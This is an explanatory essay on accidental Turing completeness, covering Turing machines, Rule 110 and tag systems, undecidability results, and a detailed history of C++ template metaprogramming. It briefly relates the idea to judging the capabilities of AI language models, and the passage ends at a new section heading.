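# Accidental Turing completeness and what it implies for judging capability

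## What Turing completeness is and when it counts as accidental

A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation that a computer program can, given enough time and memory and a suitable input. General-purpose programming languages are designed to be Turing complete. Some systems built for a much narrower job are Turing complete too, such as C++ templates, Java's type checker and the style sheets that control how web pages look. Computer scientists call this accidental Turing completeness because the designers did not intend these systems to run general programs.

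Programmers mostly share these cases as curiosities. They are also unusually clear examples of a gap between what a system is for and what it can do, because what the system can do is open to mathematical proof.

### Turing machines and the universal machine

The theory began as an attempt to define calculation. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) compares a person calculating a number on paper to a machine with finitely many internal conditions, or states. The machine works on an endless tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol, and scans one square at a time. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a table specifies which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next.

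The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a four-state machine that adds two numbers. A row of n + 1 ones represents the number n, so zero is a single 1, and one 0 separates the two numbers.

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (never happens) | write 0, go right, state 2 |
| 2 | write 1, go right, state 3 | write 1, go right, state 2 |
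| 3 | write 0, go right, state 4 | write 1, go left, state 3 |
| 4 | (never happens) | write 0, go right, stop |

To add 1 and 2, the machine starts at the left end of 110111. In state 1 it erases the first 1, leaving 010111. In state 2 it moves right to the gap and writes a 1, giving 011111. In state 3 it returns to the left edge of the block, and in state 4 it erases one more 1. The tape now holds 001111, and four ones stand for 3.

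That table can only add, but Turing also described a single machine, the universal machine, that can do the work of all the others. He first turned tables into text. State 3 becomes DAAA, symbol 1 becomes DC, and a whole table becomes one long string of such letters. The universal machine starts with another machine's string on its tape. It finds the rule that applies to the other machine's current state and symbol, writes the resulting configuration further along the tape, and repeats. Its own table never changes, so the user gets a different computation by changing what is on the tape.

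A system is Turing complete, or universal, if it can simulate every Turing machine in this way. People equate this with "any computation" because of the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that whatever a definite step-by-step procedure can compute, some Turing machine can compute. Nobody can prove the thesis, since it equates an informal idea with a formal one. The evidence for it is that separate attempts to define computation turned out to cover exactly the same problems. In 1936, independently of Turing, Emil Post described a formalism almost identical to Turing's machines, and Alonzo Church gave a quite different definition. No one has since produced a counterexample to the thesis.

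### What counts as a simulation

None of the accidental cases contains anything that looks like a tape. A proof of Turing completeness therefore needs an encoding, a fixed rule for translating a program and its data into an input for the system and the system's output back into a result. The adding machine uses a simple encoding too, because the row 1111 means 3 only to someone who knows the convention.

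Encodings also make it possible for a proof to credit a system with computation that the encoder did. If the encoder could run the program itself and write the answer into the input, even a sheet of paper would count as a universal computer. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) rule this out by requiring the encoder and decoder to be computationally simpler than the computation credited to the system. They point out that many well-known constructions leave the encoder and decoder implicit, with no check on how much computation they do.

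Given a fair encoding, simulating any one formalism already known to be universal is enough to show that a new system is Turing complete, as Karper (2013) explains in *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability*. The known formalism can run every Turing machine, so any system that can simulate it can run them too. Simulating the new system inside the known one shows very little, since a laptop can simulate a pocket calculator without making the calculator universal.

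People who write such proofs choose a target that resembles the system they are studying. A Turing machine suits any system with states and a memory it can move through. The lambda calculus, Church's notation from the 1930s, consists of functions and a single operation, substituting an argument into a function's body, so it suits systems that expand definitions. The general recursive functions start from simple arithmetic, such as adding one, and build everything else by composition, recursion and an open-ended search for the smallest number that meets a condition.

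Tag systems belong in this group, though they look too simple. A tag system holds a string of letters. At each step it looks at the first letter, deletes a fixed number of letters from the front, and adds to the end the string its rules assign to that first letter. Take the rules A → CY, C → A, Y → AAA, with two letters deleted per step. AAA becomes ACY, YCY, YAAA and then AAAAA. AAAA becomes AACY, CYCY, CYA and then AA. The rules halve an even number of As and turn an odd number x into (3x + 1)/2. This system is Liesbeth De Mol's encoding of the 3x + 1 problem, which asks whether repeating this arithmetic always leads to 1. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) uses it as an example of a computation that doesn't need a Turing machine as a starting point.

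### Rule 110 by hand

The target that turns up most often in accidental cases is simpler still. Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update at the same moment, each according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. With two possible values there are eight neighbourhoods, so the entire system fits in one table:

| Left, self, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
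|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The name comes from the bottom line, 01101110, which is 110 in binary. A 0 becomes 1 when its right neighbour is 1, a 1 becomes 0 when both neighbours are 1, and every other cell stays as it is.

Here is a row of eight cells, with 0s on either side of it, over three updates:

| | Row |
|---|---|
| Start | 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 |
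| After one update | 0 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 |
| After two | 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 |
| After three | 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 |

In the first update, the third cell has the neighbourhood 001 and becomes 1, while the fifth has 100 and stays 0. By the second row, the two groups of 1s have grown leftward until they touch. In the third update, the four cells in the middle of the solid block each have the neighbourhood 111 and become 0. These three updates use all eight entries of the table.

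Stephen Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that this rule is universal, and Cook proved it in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*. The proof uses small patterns called gliders, which travel across a repeating background and change one another when they collide. Cook arranged the collisions so that they perform the steps of a cyclic tag system, a variant of the tag system that works through a fixed list of strings in rotation. At each step, the system removes the first symbol of its data and, if that symbol was a Y, adds the current string to the end. The starting row has a repeating pattern on the left that acts as a clock, the data in the middle, and a repeating pattern on the right that holds the list of strings.

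Cook's later paper spells out the translation from a Turing machine to a tag system, then to a cyclic tag system, then to a row of bits. The sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears in the row if and only if the original machine stops.

Cook's first construction slowed the simulated machine down exponentially, but in 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found that polynomial time is enough. Cotler and colleagues worked through every translation in the chain and showed that the encoder and decoder need only polynomial time and space proportional to the input, so the rule itself does the computing. The result still requires a starting row that extends without end in both directions, with a different repeating pattern on each side. According to *Rule 110*, a page on Esolang, a wiki about unusual programming languages, it is not known whether the rule is universal from a finite starting pattern.

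Rule 110's universality makes accidental cases much easier to identify, because it is enough to show that a system can repeatedly apply an eight-entry table to a row of bits. *Threshold-based Network Structural Dynamics* (2021) remarks that this is far easier than building a Turing machine in the system, then takes this route for a model of changing networks. Wolfram Science's *The Significance of Universality in Rule 110* points out that the result was also unexpected, since Rule 110 is one of the 256 simplest rules of its kind. People had assumed that universality needs complicated rules because the only universal systems they were familiar with, computers and programming languages, are complicated.

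### Three ingredients, and where they hide

Storage that can grow, a choice that depends on what is stored, and repetition with no limit fixed in advance will usually do.

Growth matters because a system with fixed storage has a limited number of configurations. Karper calculates that a machine with m states and n squares, each holding one of k symbols, has at most n × m × kⁿ. After that many steps, it has either stopped or returned to an earlier configuration, and from then on it can only repeat itself. Real computers have finite memory too, but proofs of universality ignore that limit. The image format JPEG XL comes close to Turing completeness but falls short because its storage cannot keep growing. According to *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a catalogue by the essayist Gwern, a 50-byte file can make it run Rule 110, but the format appears to cut pictures into squares of at most 1,024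 pixels a side, and the computation cannot spread past the edge of a square.

Choice is the reason the adding machine's table has two columns. Take it away and every input goes through the same steps.

The need for open-ended repetition is less obvious. Karper describes a small language called FOR, in which a loop runs once for each item in a list that is complete before the loop begins. FOR can add, multiply, raise to powers and test for primes, but it is not universal, because every FOR program eventually stops. If someone could write an interpreter in FOR, it would take the text of any FOR program with an input and return what that program would return. A short addition would turn the interpreter into a program called *inverse*, which takes a program's text, runs that program on its own text and returns the opposite answer. When run on itself, *inverse* would have to return true exactly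 if it returned false. It could avoid this contradiction only by running forever, which no FOR program can do, so an interpreter for FOR cannot be written in FOR. Karper then adds one statement, a loop that repeats for as long as some condition holds, which makes the language universal and also allows programs that run forever.

Some ordinary features supply all three ingredients, though few designers intend them to. In repeated search-and-replace, the text is the storage, and it grows whenever a replacement is longer than what it replaces. The text also determines which replacement applies, and the process repeats until nothing matches. This is close to a tag system. Templates, which are patterns with gaps for a user to fill, have all three ingredients if a template can call itself or other templates and if the choice among versions depends on what fills the gaps. C++ templates are the leading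 example, and a passage by Arch Robison in the catalogue *Unexpectedly Turing-complete* describes them as a functional language that runs during compilation. A grid whose cells update according to their neighbours, such as a spreadsheet or an array of pixels, may be able to run Rule 110, provided that the grid can grow and the updates continue.

Gwern lists these features as warning signs and adds a subtler one, an operation whose running time is hard to predict. If the time varies with the data, the operation is probably branching on the data, and a patient person may be able to use that branching as an "if" statement.

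### What nobody can decide about a universal system

Universality limits how well anyone can predict what a system will do. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. No program does this correctly in every case. The argument uses the same self-reference as *inverse*. If there were a perfect checker, someone could write a new program that takes a program's text and uses the checker to find out whether that program stops on its own text. The new program would then loop forever if the answer is yes and stop if it is no. Given its own text, the new program would stop exactly if it did not stop, so the checker cannot exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable when no program answers every case correctly.

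Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s, extends the undecidability of halting to every property of the results programs compute that some programs have and others lack. For example, suppose a detector could always tell whether a program squares its input. To find out whether a program Q stops on some input, we could write a new program that runs Q on that input, ignores the result, and then squares whatever number the new program was given. The new program squares its input exactly if Q stops, so the detector would solve the halting problem. The theorem covers only behaviour, so it is still easy to check how long a program's text is or whether it contains a certain word.

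Any universal system inherits these limits because Turing machines can be encoded in it. Anyone who could always predict whether 01101001101000 will ever appear when Rule 110 runs from a given row could translate a Turing machine into such a row, make the prediction, and learn whether the machine stops. No general method can determine whether a Turing machine stops, so none can make this prediction either. The same reasoning applies to a template or a style sheet once someone has shown it to be universal. For some behaviors, no general method can determine whether a given input will ever produce them.

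Rice's theorem rules out a checker that accepts all inputs and never errs. This is a weaker statement than "nobody can predict the system", though writers sometimes confuse the two. Anyone can run Rule 110 for a thousand steps and see the result, and many inputs are easy to analyse. A checker can also be conservative. Karper's example is the Java compiler, which guarantees that a result is text by rejecting every program for which it cannot prove this, including many that would have been fine.

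### Accident and surprise

Gwern has the most considered list of universal systems that don't count as accidental. He excludes FRACTRAN, a tiny language made of fractions, because John Conway designed it to be universal. He also excludes Malbolge, a language deliberately made horrible to program in. People often cite Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a grid, as the classic case of accidental universality, but Gwern excludes it because Conway picked its rules from a large set of candidates for behaviour that looked rich enough to be interesting in ways that included universality. He excludes most video games, many of them because their makers deliberately built in a scripting language, and mechanical computers made of Lego or dominoes, because everyone already knows mechanical computers work.

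Gwern leaves configuration formats and text-editing tools off his list of surprisingly Turing-complete systems. He grants that they are "accidentally" complete, but excludes them because they almost always turn out that way and no longer surprise him. He concedes that what is surprising may differ from person to person. The list does include heart cells, whose interactions can form logic gates, though he notes that this is perhaps not so surprising.

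There are therefore two tests for whether Turing completeness is accidental. The first is whether the designers intended general programming, which is a fact about the system's history. The second is whether the result is surprising, which depends on the observer and can change as the surprise fades. Someone who shares Wolfram's view that the threshold of universality is ["remarkably easy to reach"](Wolfram Science) will hardly ever be surprised.

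Intention is the better test for comparing a system's purpose with its ability. Turing completeness is then accidental in any system whose designers did not mean it to run general programs. This again includes the text editors and configuration formats, even if an expert finds them dull. The distinction does not apply to Rule 110, because it is one of 256 possible tables and nobody designed it for any job.

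### Capability, elicitation and intended purpose

Three terms help apply the comparison outside this area of computer science. A system's intended purpose is the use for which its maker designs, describes or sells it. A capability is anything the system can do under some input and some conditions, whether or not anyone built it or normally uses it for that. Elicitation is the search for a way to make the system show a capability. For a style sheet, whose purpose is to set fonts and colours, that means finding a clever encoding. For an AI language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, it means trying prompts, tools, extra computation or further training.

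For the style sheet, a single proof shows that the capability exists, whatever the designers intended. Such proofs are rarely available for language models. A company sells a model for certain uses, testers spend limited time and money looking for what else it can do, and somebody has to decide how to treat it before the search is complete. Should that decision depend on what the model was made for, or on what a determined person could get it to do?

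## C++ templates: how a compiler was found to run programs

C++ is a general-purpose programming language, so its programs can compute anything when they run. Its accidental Turing completeness is in the compiler, which translates C++ text into instructions for a processor. In 1994 Erwin Unruh, who represented Siemens on the C++ standards committee, presented a program at a committee meeting that made the compiler do arithmetic during translation. Nine years later, two proofs showed that a programmer can make a C++ compiler carry out any computation before the translated program starts.

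### What templates were for

The designers of C++ meant templates for code reuse, as Todd Veldhuizen explained in *C++ Templates as Partial Evaluation* in 1999. A programmer who needs a list of four integers and a list of nine decimal numbers would otherwise write nearly the same code twice. A template lets the programmer write the code once, with gaps for the type of item and the length. When the program mentions `Vector<int, 4>`, the compiler makes a copy of the template with `int` and 4 in the gaps, a step called template instantiation.

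Other features of templates, each sensible on its own, turned this copying into computation. A template can refer to itself with different parameters, which gives recursion. A programmer can also write a separate version for certain parameters, and the compiler picks the most specific version whose pattern fits. This is specialisation. Finally, a template can contain a named number or type that code elsewhere can look up. The following template uses all of this to raise a number to a power:

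```
template<int base, int n> struct Power          { enum { value = base * Power<base, n-1>::value }; };
template<int base>        struct Power<base, 0> { enum { value = 1 }; };
```

The `enum` gives a whole number a name. To find `Power<5, 3>::value`, the compiler needs 5 times `Power<5, 2>::value`, so it instantiates that template, which requires `Power<5, 1>`, which requires `Power<5, 0>`. The second line matches `Power<5, 0>` more closely than the first line does, so the compiler uses it and gets 1. It then multiplies by 5 three times to get 125. The translated program contains the number 125 as if the programmer had typed it.

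Cheshire (2002), in *Template Metaprogramming*, sets out how the parts of an ordinary program correspond to features of templates:

| In an ordinary program | In templates |
|---|---|
| Calling a function | Instantiating a template |
| Choosing between cases | Specialisation |
| Returning a number | A named number inside the template |
| Returning a type | A named type inside the template |
| Repeating with a loop | Recursion |
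| Changing a variable | Not available |

The last row makes C++ templates a functional language, where programs compute by applying functions and never change a value once it exists. Cheshire credits a 2001 talk by Gabriel Dos Reis with modelling template programs in Scheme, another functional language.

Templates can also store data, because a type can contain other types. Cheshire builds a list of three types as `List<int, List<double, List<char, Null>>>`. A template called `Length` counts its elements. The general version adds one to the length of the rest of the list, and a specialised version for `Null` gives zero, so the answer is 3. The language sets no limit on how deeply types can nest, so this storage can keep growing. With specialisation and recursion, this storage gives templates everything a universal system usually needs.

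### Unruh's prime numbers

Modernes C++'s *Template Metaprogramming* reprints the text of Unruh's original program. It tests each number for divisors with a template called `is_prime<p, i>`, which asks whether any number from i down to 2 divides p. The result is a number called `prim`, with this definition:

```
prim = (p % i) && is_prime<(i > 2 ? p : 0), i-1>::prim
```

`p % i` is the remainder when p is divided by i, `&&` means "and", and any number other than 0 counts as true. The expression `i > 2 ? p : 0` means "p if i is greater than 2, otherwise 0".

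To test 7, the compiler starts with i = 6 and works down to 2. The remainders are 1, 2, 3, 1 and 1. None is 0, so every part of the "and" so far is true. At i = 2 the template passes on 0 instead of 7, so the compiler needs `is_prime<0, 1>`. Unruh wrote a specialised version for this case, and it holds 1, so the whole chain is true and 7 is prime. For 9, the remainder at i = 3 is 0, so the result is false.

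The recursion needs the switch to 0. An ordinary program stops evaluating an "and" at the first false part, but a compiler instantiates the templates an expression mentions whether or not their values matter. The chain therefore has to reach a handwritten stopping point even when the answer is already known, and changing p to 0 lets one stopping point work for every p. Vandevoorde and Josuttis (2002), in *C++ Templates*, describe the same behaviour in a template that finds square roots. The compiler instantiates both branches of every choice, so finding the root of N takes almost 2N instantiations. When they make the choice by specialisation instead, the number grows only with the logarithm of N.

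Unruh still needed a way to see the answers, since templates cannot print anything. He used a type called `D<i>`, which carries the number i in its name and can be created only from a pointer (a memory address). In C++, the number 0 can stand for the null pointer, which points to nothing, but no other whole number converts to a pointer automatically. The program tries to create a `D<i>` from `prim`. If i is composite, `prim` is 0 and the conversion is allowed. If i is prime, `prim` is 1, so the conversion fails and the compiler reports an error that names the type. The error messages Veldhuizen reproduces list failed conversions to `D<2>`, `D<3>`, `D<5>`, `D<7>` and `D<11>`.

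### What later standards did to the program

The original program is no longer valid C++. Its specialisations lack the `template<>` prefix that the standard now requires. Nothing in the program calls the functions containing the failing conversions, so a modern compiler would not need to generate those functions. With Unruh's help, Vandevoorde and Josuttis published a revision that fixes both problems. It also writes the conversion as `prim ? 1 : 0`, which turns the result into an ordinary integer.

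A later change to the rules on null pointers broke the revised version too. Under the old wording, any constant expression that equaled zero could serve as a null pointer. The C++ committee, WG21, recorded a strong consensus in July 2009 that only a 0 written in the program should count, and it adopted the rule in April 2013. Unruh's program calculates its 0, so under the new rule that 0 fails to convert to a pointer, just as a 1 does. The program therefore produces an error for every number it checks, prime or not.

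GCC, the GNU project's compiler, adopted part of the rule in August 2011, before the formal decision, for programs written to the new C++11 standard (GCC, 2011). A test for another compiler, Clang, requires it to accept a template's number as a null pointer in C++98 mode and to report an error in C++11 mode. ISO's *Annex C (informative) Compatibility*, the part of the standard that lists such breaks, warns that valid older code may fail to compile and gives the reason for the change as "removing surprising interactions with templates and constant expressions".

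The new rule affected only how the program displayed its answers. A modern compiler still works out which numbers are prime, and a small repair makes the answers visible again. In 2018 Juan Dent, in *Metaprogram stops reporting at the first error*, posted a version copied from the second edition of the book. An extra template supplies the integer 1 for a prime and a real pointer for a composite number, so the conversion again fails only for primes. Another user compiled it with Clang in C++17 mode and got errors only for 17, 13, 11, 7, 5, 3 and 2. Dent's own compiler, Microsoft's Visual C++, stopped after 17, and the other user could not get the full list from GCC either. How much of the list appears therefore depends on how long a compiler keeps reporting errors, which the standard does not specify.

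Listing primes doesn't prove Turing completeness. Unruh's program calculates with ordinary fixed-size C++ integers, so it doesn't use storage that can grow. Unruh stated that templates could compute any computable function, but he seems not to have published a proof. By 2003 programmers treated the claim as a "folk theorem", as Veldhuizen called it.

### Veldhuizen's Turing machine

Veldhuizen's *C++ Templates are Turing Complete*, a three-page note from 2003, proves the claim by building Turing machines out of templates. It starts with a machine that replaces a row of a's with blanks, written #, and then stops. In each step this machine either writes a symbol or moves, but never both:

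| State | If the square holds a | If the square holds # |
|---|---|---|
| q0 | write #, state q1 | write #, halt |
| q1 | write a, state q0 | go right, state q0 |

Each state and each symbol becomes an empty type, such as `Q0` or `A`, because the compiler only has to distinguish them by name.

The tape is split into the symbols to the left of the machine, the symbol under it, and the symbols to its right. The left and right parts are nested lists like Cheshire's, and the left one is stored in reverse so that the symbol nearest the machine is at the front. If the tape reads a b c d e and the machine is at d, the left list is c, b, a, the current symbol is d, and the right list contains only e. The machine moves one square by putting the current symbol on the front of one list and taking the next symbol off the front of the other, so the compiler never has to search through the tape.

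Each entry of the machine's table becomes a specialisation. For example, the specialisation of `TransitionFunction` for `Q0` and `A` contains two named types, one for the next state (`Q1`) and one for the action ("write a blank").

Another template, `Configuration`, takes the state, the pieces of tape and the table as its parameters. It looks up the next state and action, then passes them to `ApplyAction`, which has five versions. One writes a symbol, one moves left and one moves right. A fourth handles a move past the right-hand end of the tape by adding a blank. Each of these four refers to the next `Configuration`, so the compiler must instantiate it, and that configuration refers to the one after it.

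The fifth version, for halting, deliberately lacks the type `halted_configuration`, which all the other versions look for. The compiler reports that the name is missing and prints the full type it searched, including the contents of the tape.

The starting tape aaa takes the compiler through these configurations:

| Step | State | Left list | Current | Right list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | q0 | empty | a | a a |
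| 1 | q1 | empty | # | a a |
| 2 | q0 | # | a | a |
| 3 | q1 | # | # | a |
| 4 | q0 | # # | a | empty |
| 5 | q1 | # # | # | empty |
| 6 | q0 | # # # | # | empty |
| 7 | halt | # # # | # | empty |

In step 6 the machine moves right from the last square, so the compiler uses the version that supplies a fresh blank. In step 7 the machine reads this blank in state q0 and halts. Veldhuizen compiled the program with GNU compiler 2.95.2. The compiler's error message lists the latest instantiation first, so a reader can follow the whole computation from the bottom up.

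The same method works for any Turing machine, including a universal one. The programmer defines a type for each state and symbol and a specialisation for each table entry, and the compiler then carries out the machine's steps. The encoding is fair because the programmer copies the table entry by entry, without needing to know what the machine will do.

Veldhuizen notes that if compilers had no limit on template instantiation, no program could always tell whether a compiler would finish compiling a given piece of C++. This follows from the halting problem.

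### Böhme and Manthey's recursive functions

In the same year, Böhme and Manthey, two computer scientists at the University of Lübeck, published a proof that templates can express all the general recursive functions, including those that need an open-ended search. Their proof did not use a Turing machine's tape.

A C++ program can represent numbers as types. The type `zero` stands for 0, and `suc<T>` stands for the number after T, so 2 is `suc<suc<zero>>`. This notation is clumsy for large numbers, but it lets numbers grow without limit, which the built-in integers can't do. A function is a template that takes number types as parameters and defines its result as a type named `val`. For example, `plus2` takes T and defines `val` as `suc<suc<T>>`. To see the result for 1, a programmer can try to convert it to an ordinary integer. The compiler then reports an error because it found `suc<suc<suc<zero>>>`,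 which stands for 3, where it expected an integer.

Recursion needs two versions of a template. One, specialised for `zero`, gives the starting value, and the general one computes the value for y from the value for y − 1. Adding composition gives the primitive recursive functions, which include most everyday arithmetic. If nothing limits the recursion, templates can compute anything computable, as Vandevoorde and Josuttis say. Earlier in the same chapter, they wrongly describe template instantiation as a primitive recursive language, which would put it on a level with the small language FOR, in which every program stops.

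Open-ended search makes the difference. Given a function h, the task is to find the smallest y for which h(x, y) = 0. Böhme and Manthey do this with a function mu that carries the number y it will try next and the result p of the previous try:

- if p = 0, mu(h, x, y, p) = y − 1
- otherwise, mu(h, x, y, p) = mu(h, x, y + 1, h(x, y))

The search starts from mu(h, x, 0, 1). Suppose x is 2 and h(x, y) is x − y, or 0 if that is negative. The search tries y = 0 and gets 2, then y = 1 and gets 1, then y = 2 and gets 0. By then y has increased to 3, so the function returns 3 − 1 = 2. In C++, a specialised version for `zero` handles the first line and the general template handles the second. If h never reaches 0, the compiler keeps instantiating templates forever or until it hits a limit.

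Veldhuizen's construction is easier to check against a known machine, because each of the machine's steps appears in the compiler's output. Böhme and Manthey's construction is shorter and closer to how people write template programs.

They also answer an objection that applies to both proofs. In both, the result appears in an error message, and the C++ standard does not specify what error messages contain. A compiler that printed only the word "error" would still comply, which raises the question of whether it had computed anything.

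Böhme and Manthey show that the compiler must have computed f(x). They add two dummy members to `suc<T>`, a T and an integer, so that the type for each number takes up more memory than the type for the number before. (If a single integer disappeared into padding, as it might on some machines, they would add more.) They then have the program create a variable of the type that represents f(x). The compiler has to work out how much memory this variable needs, and since each number's type has a different size, this means finding f(x). In practice, programmers don't need error messages to get a result from templates. Veldhuizen's 1999 paper uses a power computed by templates as the length of an array, so the result ends up in the compiled program.

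### What the proofs assume

Both proofs need a compiler with no limit on instantiation, which no real computer can provide. They also lack a formal definition of what templates do. Veldhuizen's key step is a lemma that if the machine reaches a certain configuration, the compiler will instantiate the corresponding type. He acknowledges that a strict proof would have to begin with a mathematical account of template instantiation, and he knew of no attempt to write one. He says instead that the lemma will be apparent to anyone who knows templates and is willing to read the code carefully.

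This gap is real but narrow. The construction uses only pattern matching and named types, which ordinary template code uses all the time, so a reading of the C++ standard that ruled out Veldhuizen's templates would probably rule out everyday ones too. Anyone can also compile the example and compare the compiler's messages with the predicted steps.

### Seventeen levels

Compilers limit the depth of template instantiation because they cannot determine in advance whether a chain of instantiations will end. Veldhuizen's 1999 paper illustrates the difficulty with a template called `ulam`, which repeats the arithmetic of the 3x + 1 problem and stops when it reaches 1. When he wrote, it was unknown whether every starting number leads to 1, so nobody could guarantee that the instantiations would always end.

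The draft C++ standard of 1995 allowed compilers to limit the depth of nested instantiations and recommended a minimum of 17. Compilers adopted the limit, and many let the programmer raise it. Cheshire set it to 99 levels for a program that counts the ways to make change. According to cppreference.com's *Template Metaprogramming*, the standard now recommends at least 1,024 levels and lets a compiler respond to endless recursion in any way.

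Even the larger limits are easy to reach. An example on C++ Insights, a website that shows how a compiler processes a program, tests whether a number is prime by trying one divisor per level of template recursion, starting from 2. It rules out 2,000 on the first try because 2 divides it. For 2,003, which is prime, it would need about 2,000 levels, but the compiler stops at 900.

A depth limit guarantees that the compiler will eventually stop, but gives little indication of when. Veldhuizen shows this with a program of about a dozen lines that obeys the limit of 17. Its template, `K17`, refers to itself five times at the next level down, stopping at the seventeenth level. Each reference also includes the entire type above it as a parameter, so the resulting types are all different and the compiler can't reuse earlier work.

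Veldhuizen gives the number of instantiations as 5¹⁷, or 762,939,453,125. This is too high. His levels run from 0 to 16, with one instantiation at level 0, five at level 1, 25 at level 2, and so on to 5¹⁶ at level 16. The total is

1 + 5 + 5² + … + 5¹⁶ = (5¹⁷ − 1)/4 = 190,734,863,281

or about 191 billion, a quarter of his figure. His argument survives the correction. At a million instantiations per second, the compiler would still need about 53 hours, and a programmer who wants a longer wait can replace the five references with fifty. With 1,024 levels, even two references per level would produce a total with more than 300 digits.

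Type names can also grow unmanageably long. Vandevoorde and Josuttis describe a template that, at each level, builds a type containing two copies of the type from the level below. After ten levels, early compilers internally stored a name of well over 10,000 characters. Newer compilers compress it to a few hundred.

Böhme and Manthey call the situation a dilemma because programmers want both powerful compile-time computation and a guarantee that the compiler will finish in reasonable time. They add that programmers already accept responsibility for how long their programs run, and could get used to the same responsibility for compilation.

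### Why nobody can always parse C++

A compiler begins by parsing a program, which means working out its grammatical structure. In most programming languages it can do this without running anything, but in C++ the grammatical structure of a line can depend on the result of a template computation.

*Proving that C++'s grammar is undecidable* (2020) builds an example from a puzzle that Emil Post devised. The player has an unlimited supply of a few kinds of domino, each with one string of letters on its top half and another on its bottom half. The aim is to lay dominoes in a row so that the top and the bottom read the same. Take these three kinds:

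| Domino | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | bba | ab | a |
| Bottom | bb | aa | baa |

The row 1, 2, 1, 3 solves the puzzle because the top and bottom both read bbaabbbaa. No program can decide for every set of dominoes whether a solution exists, since such a program could also solve the halting problem.

The author writes templates that search through longer and longer rows of dominoes. If the search succeeds, a name inside a template stands for the type `int`, and if it fails, the name stands for the number 0. The program then puts this name in the brackets of `int x(...)`. The line `int x(int)` declares a function that takes an integer, while `int x(0)` creates a variable with the value 0. A compiler that could always distinguish these two cases could therefore determine whether the dominoes have a solution.

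The author mistakenly describes the line as a variable declaration whenever the puzzle has no solution. The search as described adds every domino to every row, so it never runs out of rows to try, and the compiler would search forever without reaching the variable declaration. The conclusion still holds, because no program can determine for every set of dominoes whether the line declares a function. The difficulty comes entirely from searches that never end, since the compiler can parse the line in all other cases by running the search. Real compilers stop long searches at a depth limit and reject the program, including some programs that a compiler without the limit would parse correctly.

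### How the accident became a feature

Programmers had a practical reason to use the accident. Scientific software needs arrays and matrices, and Veldhuizen reports that C++ array libraries originally ran 3 to 20 times slower than equivalent low-level code. Templates let the compiler do part of the work in advance. For example, a program would normally use a loop to multiply two short lists of numbers item by item and add up the results. A template can unroll the loop by making the compiler write out the three multiplications and two additions for lists of three, so the finished program doesn't need a loop. Veldhuizen popularized the technique in 1995, and numerical computing libraries adopted it. One of them, MTL, was sometimes faster than the libraries that hardware makers supplied for their own machines.

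The code was unpleasant to write. Cheshire noted that programmers can't step through a compilation to find a mistake, and proposed that they write ordinary C++ functions and have a tool translate them into templates. Veldhuizen called the compile-time part of the language "maddeningly limited", since it had no decimal numbers, no objects and no way to change anything. In his 1999 paper, he wished for a compile-time language that looked almost the same as the ordinary one. He also wanted reflection, the ability of a program to examine its own types, so that a library could check its parameters and produce a readable error message.

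The committee later provided much of this. C++11, the 2011 edition of the standard, added a type-traits library of templates that check the properties of types and convert one type to another. Programmers had been writing such templates themselves. One of Veldhuizen's examples chooses the type for an average, since the average of several integers may not be an integer. C++11 also introduced `constexpr`, a keyword that marks a function the compiler can run while compiling. Modernes C++ presents these functions as a replacement for the "magic" of template programs. With `constexpr`, `Power` can be written as a normal function that a beginner can read, without Cheshire's translator. C++26 adds reflection, which lets a program fill in a template's parameters by calling a function.

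These features exist to let programmers compute during compilation. If "accidental" means unintended, computation in a C++ compiler was accidental in 1994 but is now part of the design.

### Friend injection

The newer features also had an unintended use. Esolang's *Mutable compile-time state in C++* explains that functions marked `constexpr` are supposed to behave like mathematical functions, always giving the same result for the same input. In 2015 the programmer Filip Roséen published three posts showing how to get different results from the same expression at different points in a program. Most earlier tricks of this kind had broken some rule that compilers do not have to enforce, but Roséen's techniques were valid C++.

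They rely on friend functions, which a class allows to use its private data. A programmer can write a friend function's body inside the class. If the class is a template, the body does not exist until the compiler instantiates the template. Until then, the function can have a name but no body.

Another template can test whether the body exists yet. If filling in a template's parameters produces invalid code, the C++ compiler discards that template without reporting an error and tries the next candidate. A programmer can offer two candidates, one that is valid only if the function has a body and one that is always valid, and see which the compiler chooses. The result changes from "no" to "yes" once something has instantiated the class, so instantiation has the effect of writing to memory.

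A row of these functions makes a counter. Each time the program uses the counter, the compiler finds the first function without a body, returns its position in the row and gives it a body, so the next use returns a number one higher. People call this stateful metaprogramming because the compiler now keeps information from one use to the next. This supplies the entry for changing a variable that was missing from the table of correspondences above.

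On 26 April 2015, David Krauss replied in the discussion *non-constant constant-expressions, is it really possible?* (2015) that he had already drafted part of a defect report on friend functions in templates. The next day, Smith added the technique to the C++ committee's issues list as *Stateful metaprogramming via friend injection* (2015), commenting that it "is arcane and should be made ill-formed", meaning that it should no longer be valid C++. In May, the committee's core working group agreed but did not yet know how to prohibit it. The issue was still open in the March 2026 list.

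*P2996 and stateful metaprogramming* (Davydov, 2024) explains one reason stateful metaprogramming is awkward. The standard gives compilers some freedom over when they instantiate a template, which is harmless as long as nobody can observe the order. Once a program can count instantiations, two correct compilers may give different answers, and the standard would have to prescribe an order it has so far left open. Davydov was writing to the committee about P2996, the proposal to add reflection to C++, because one of its examples showed an easier way to build a compile-time counter.

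Programmers have since combined the two. *Implementing Constexpr Parameters Using C++26 Reflection (Kind Of)* uses reflection to put a value passed to a function into a template that defines a friend function, so that later code can retrieve the value during compilation. A follow-up by the same author, *Exploring Mutable Consteval State in C++26*, examines what else the technique can do.

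## Type checkers and parsers: which features make them Turing complete

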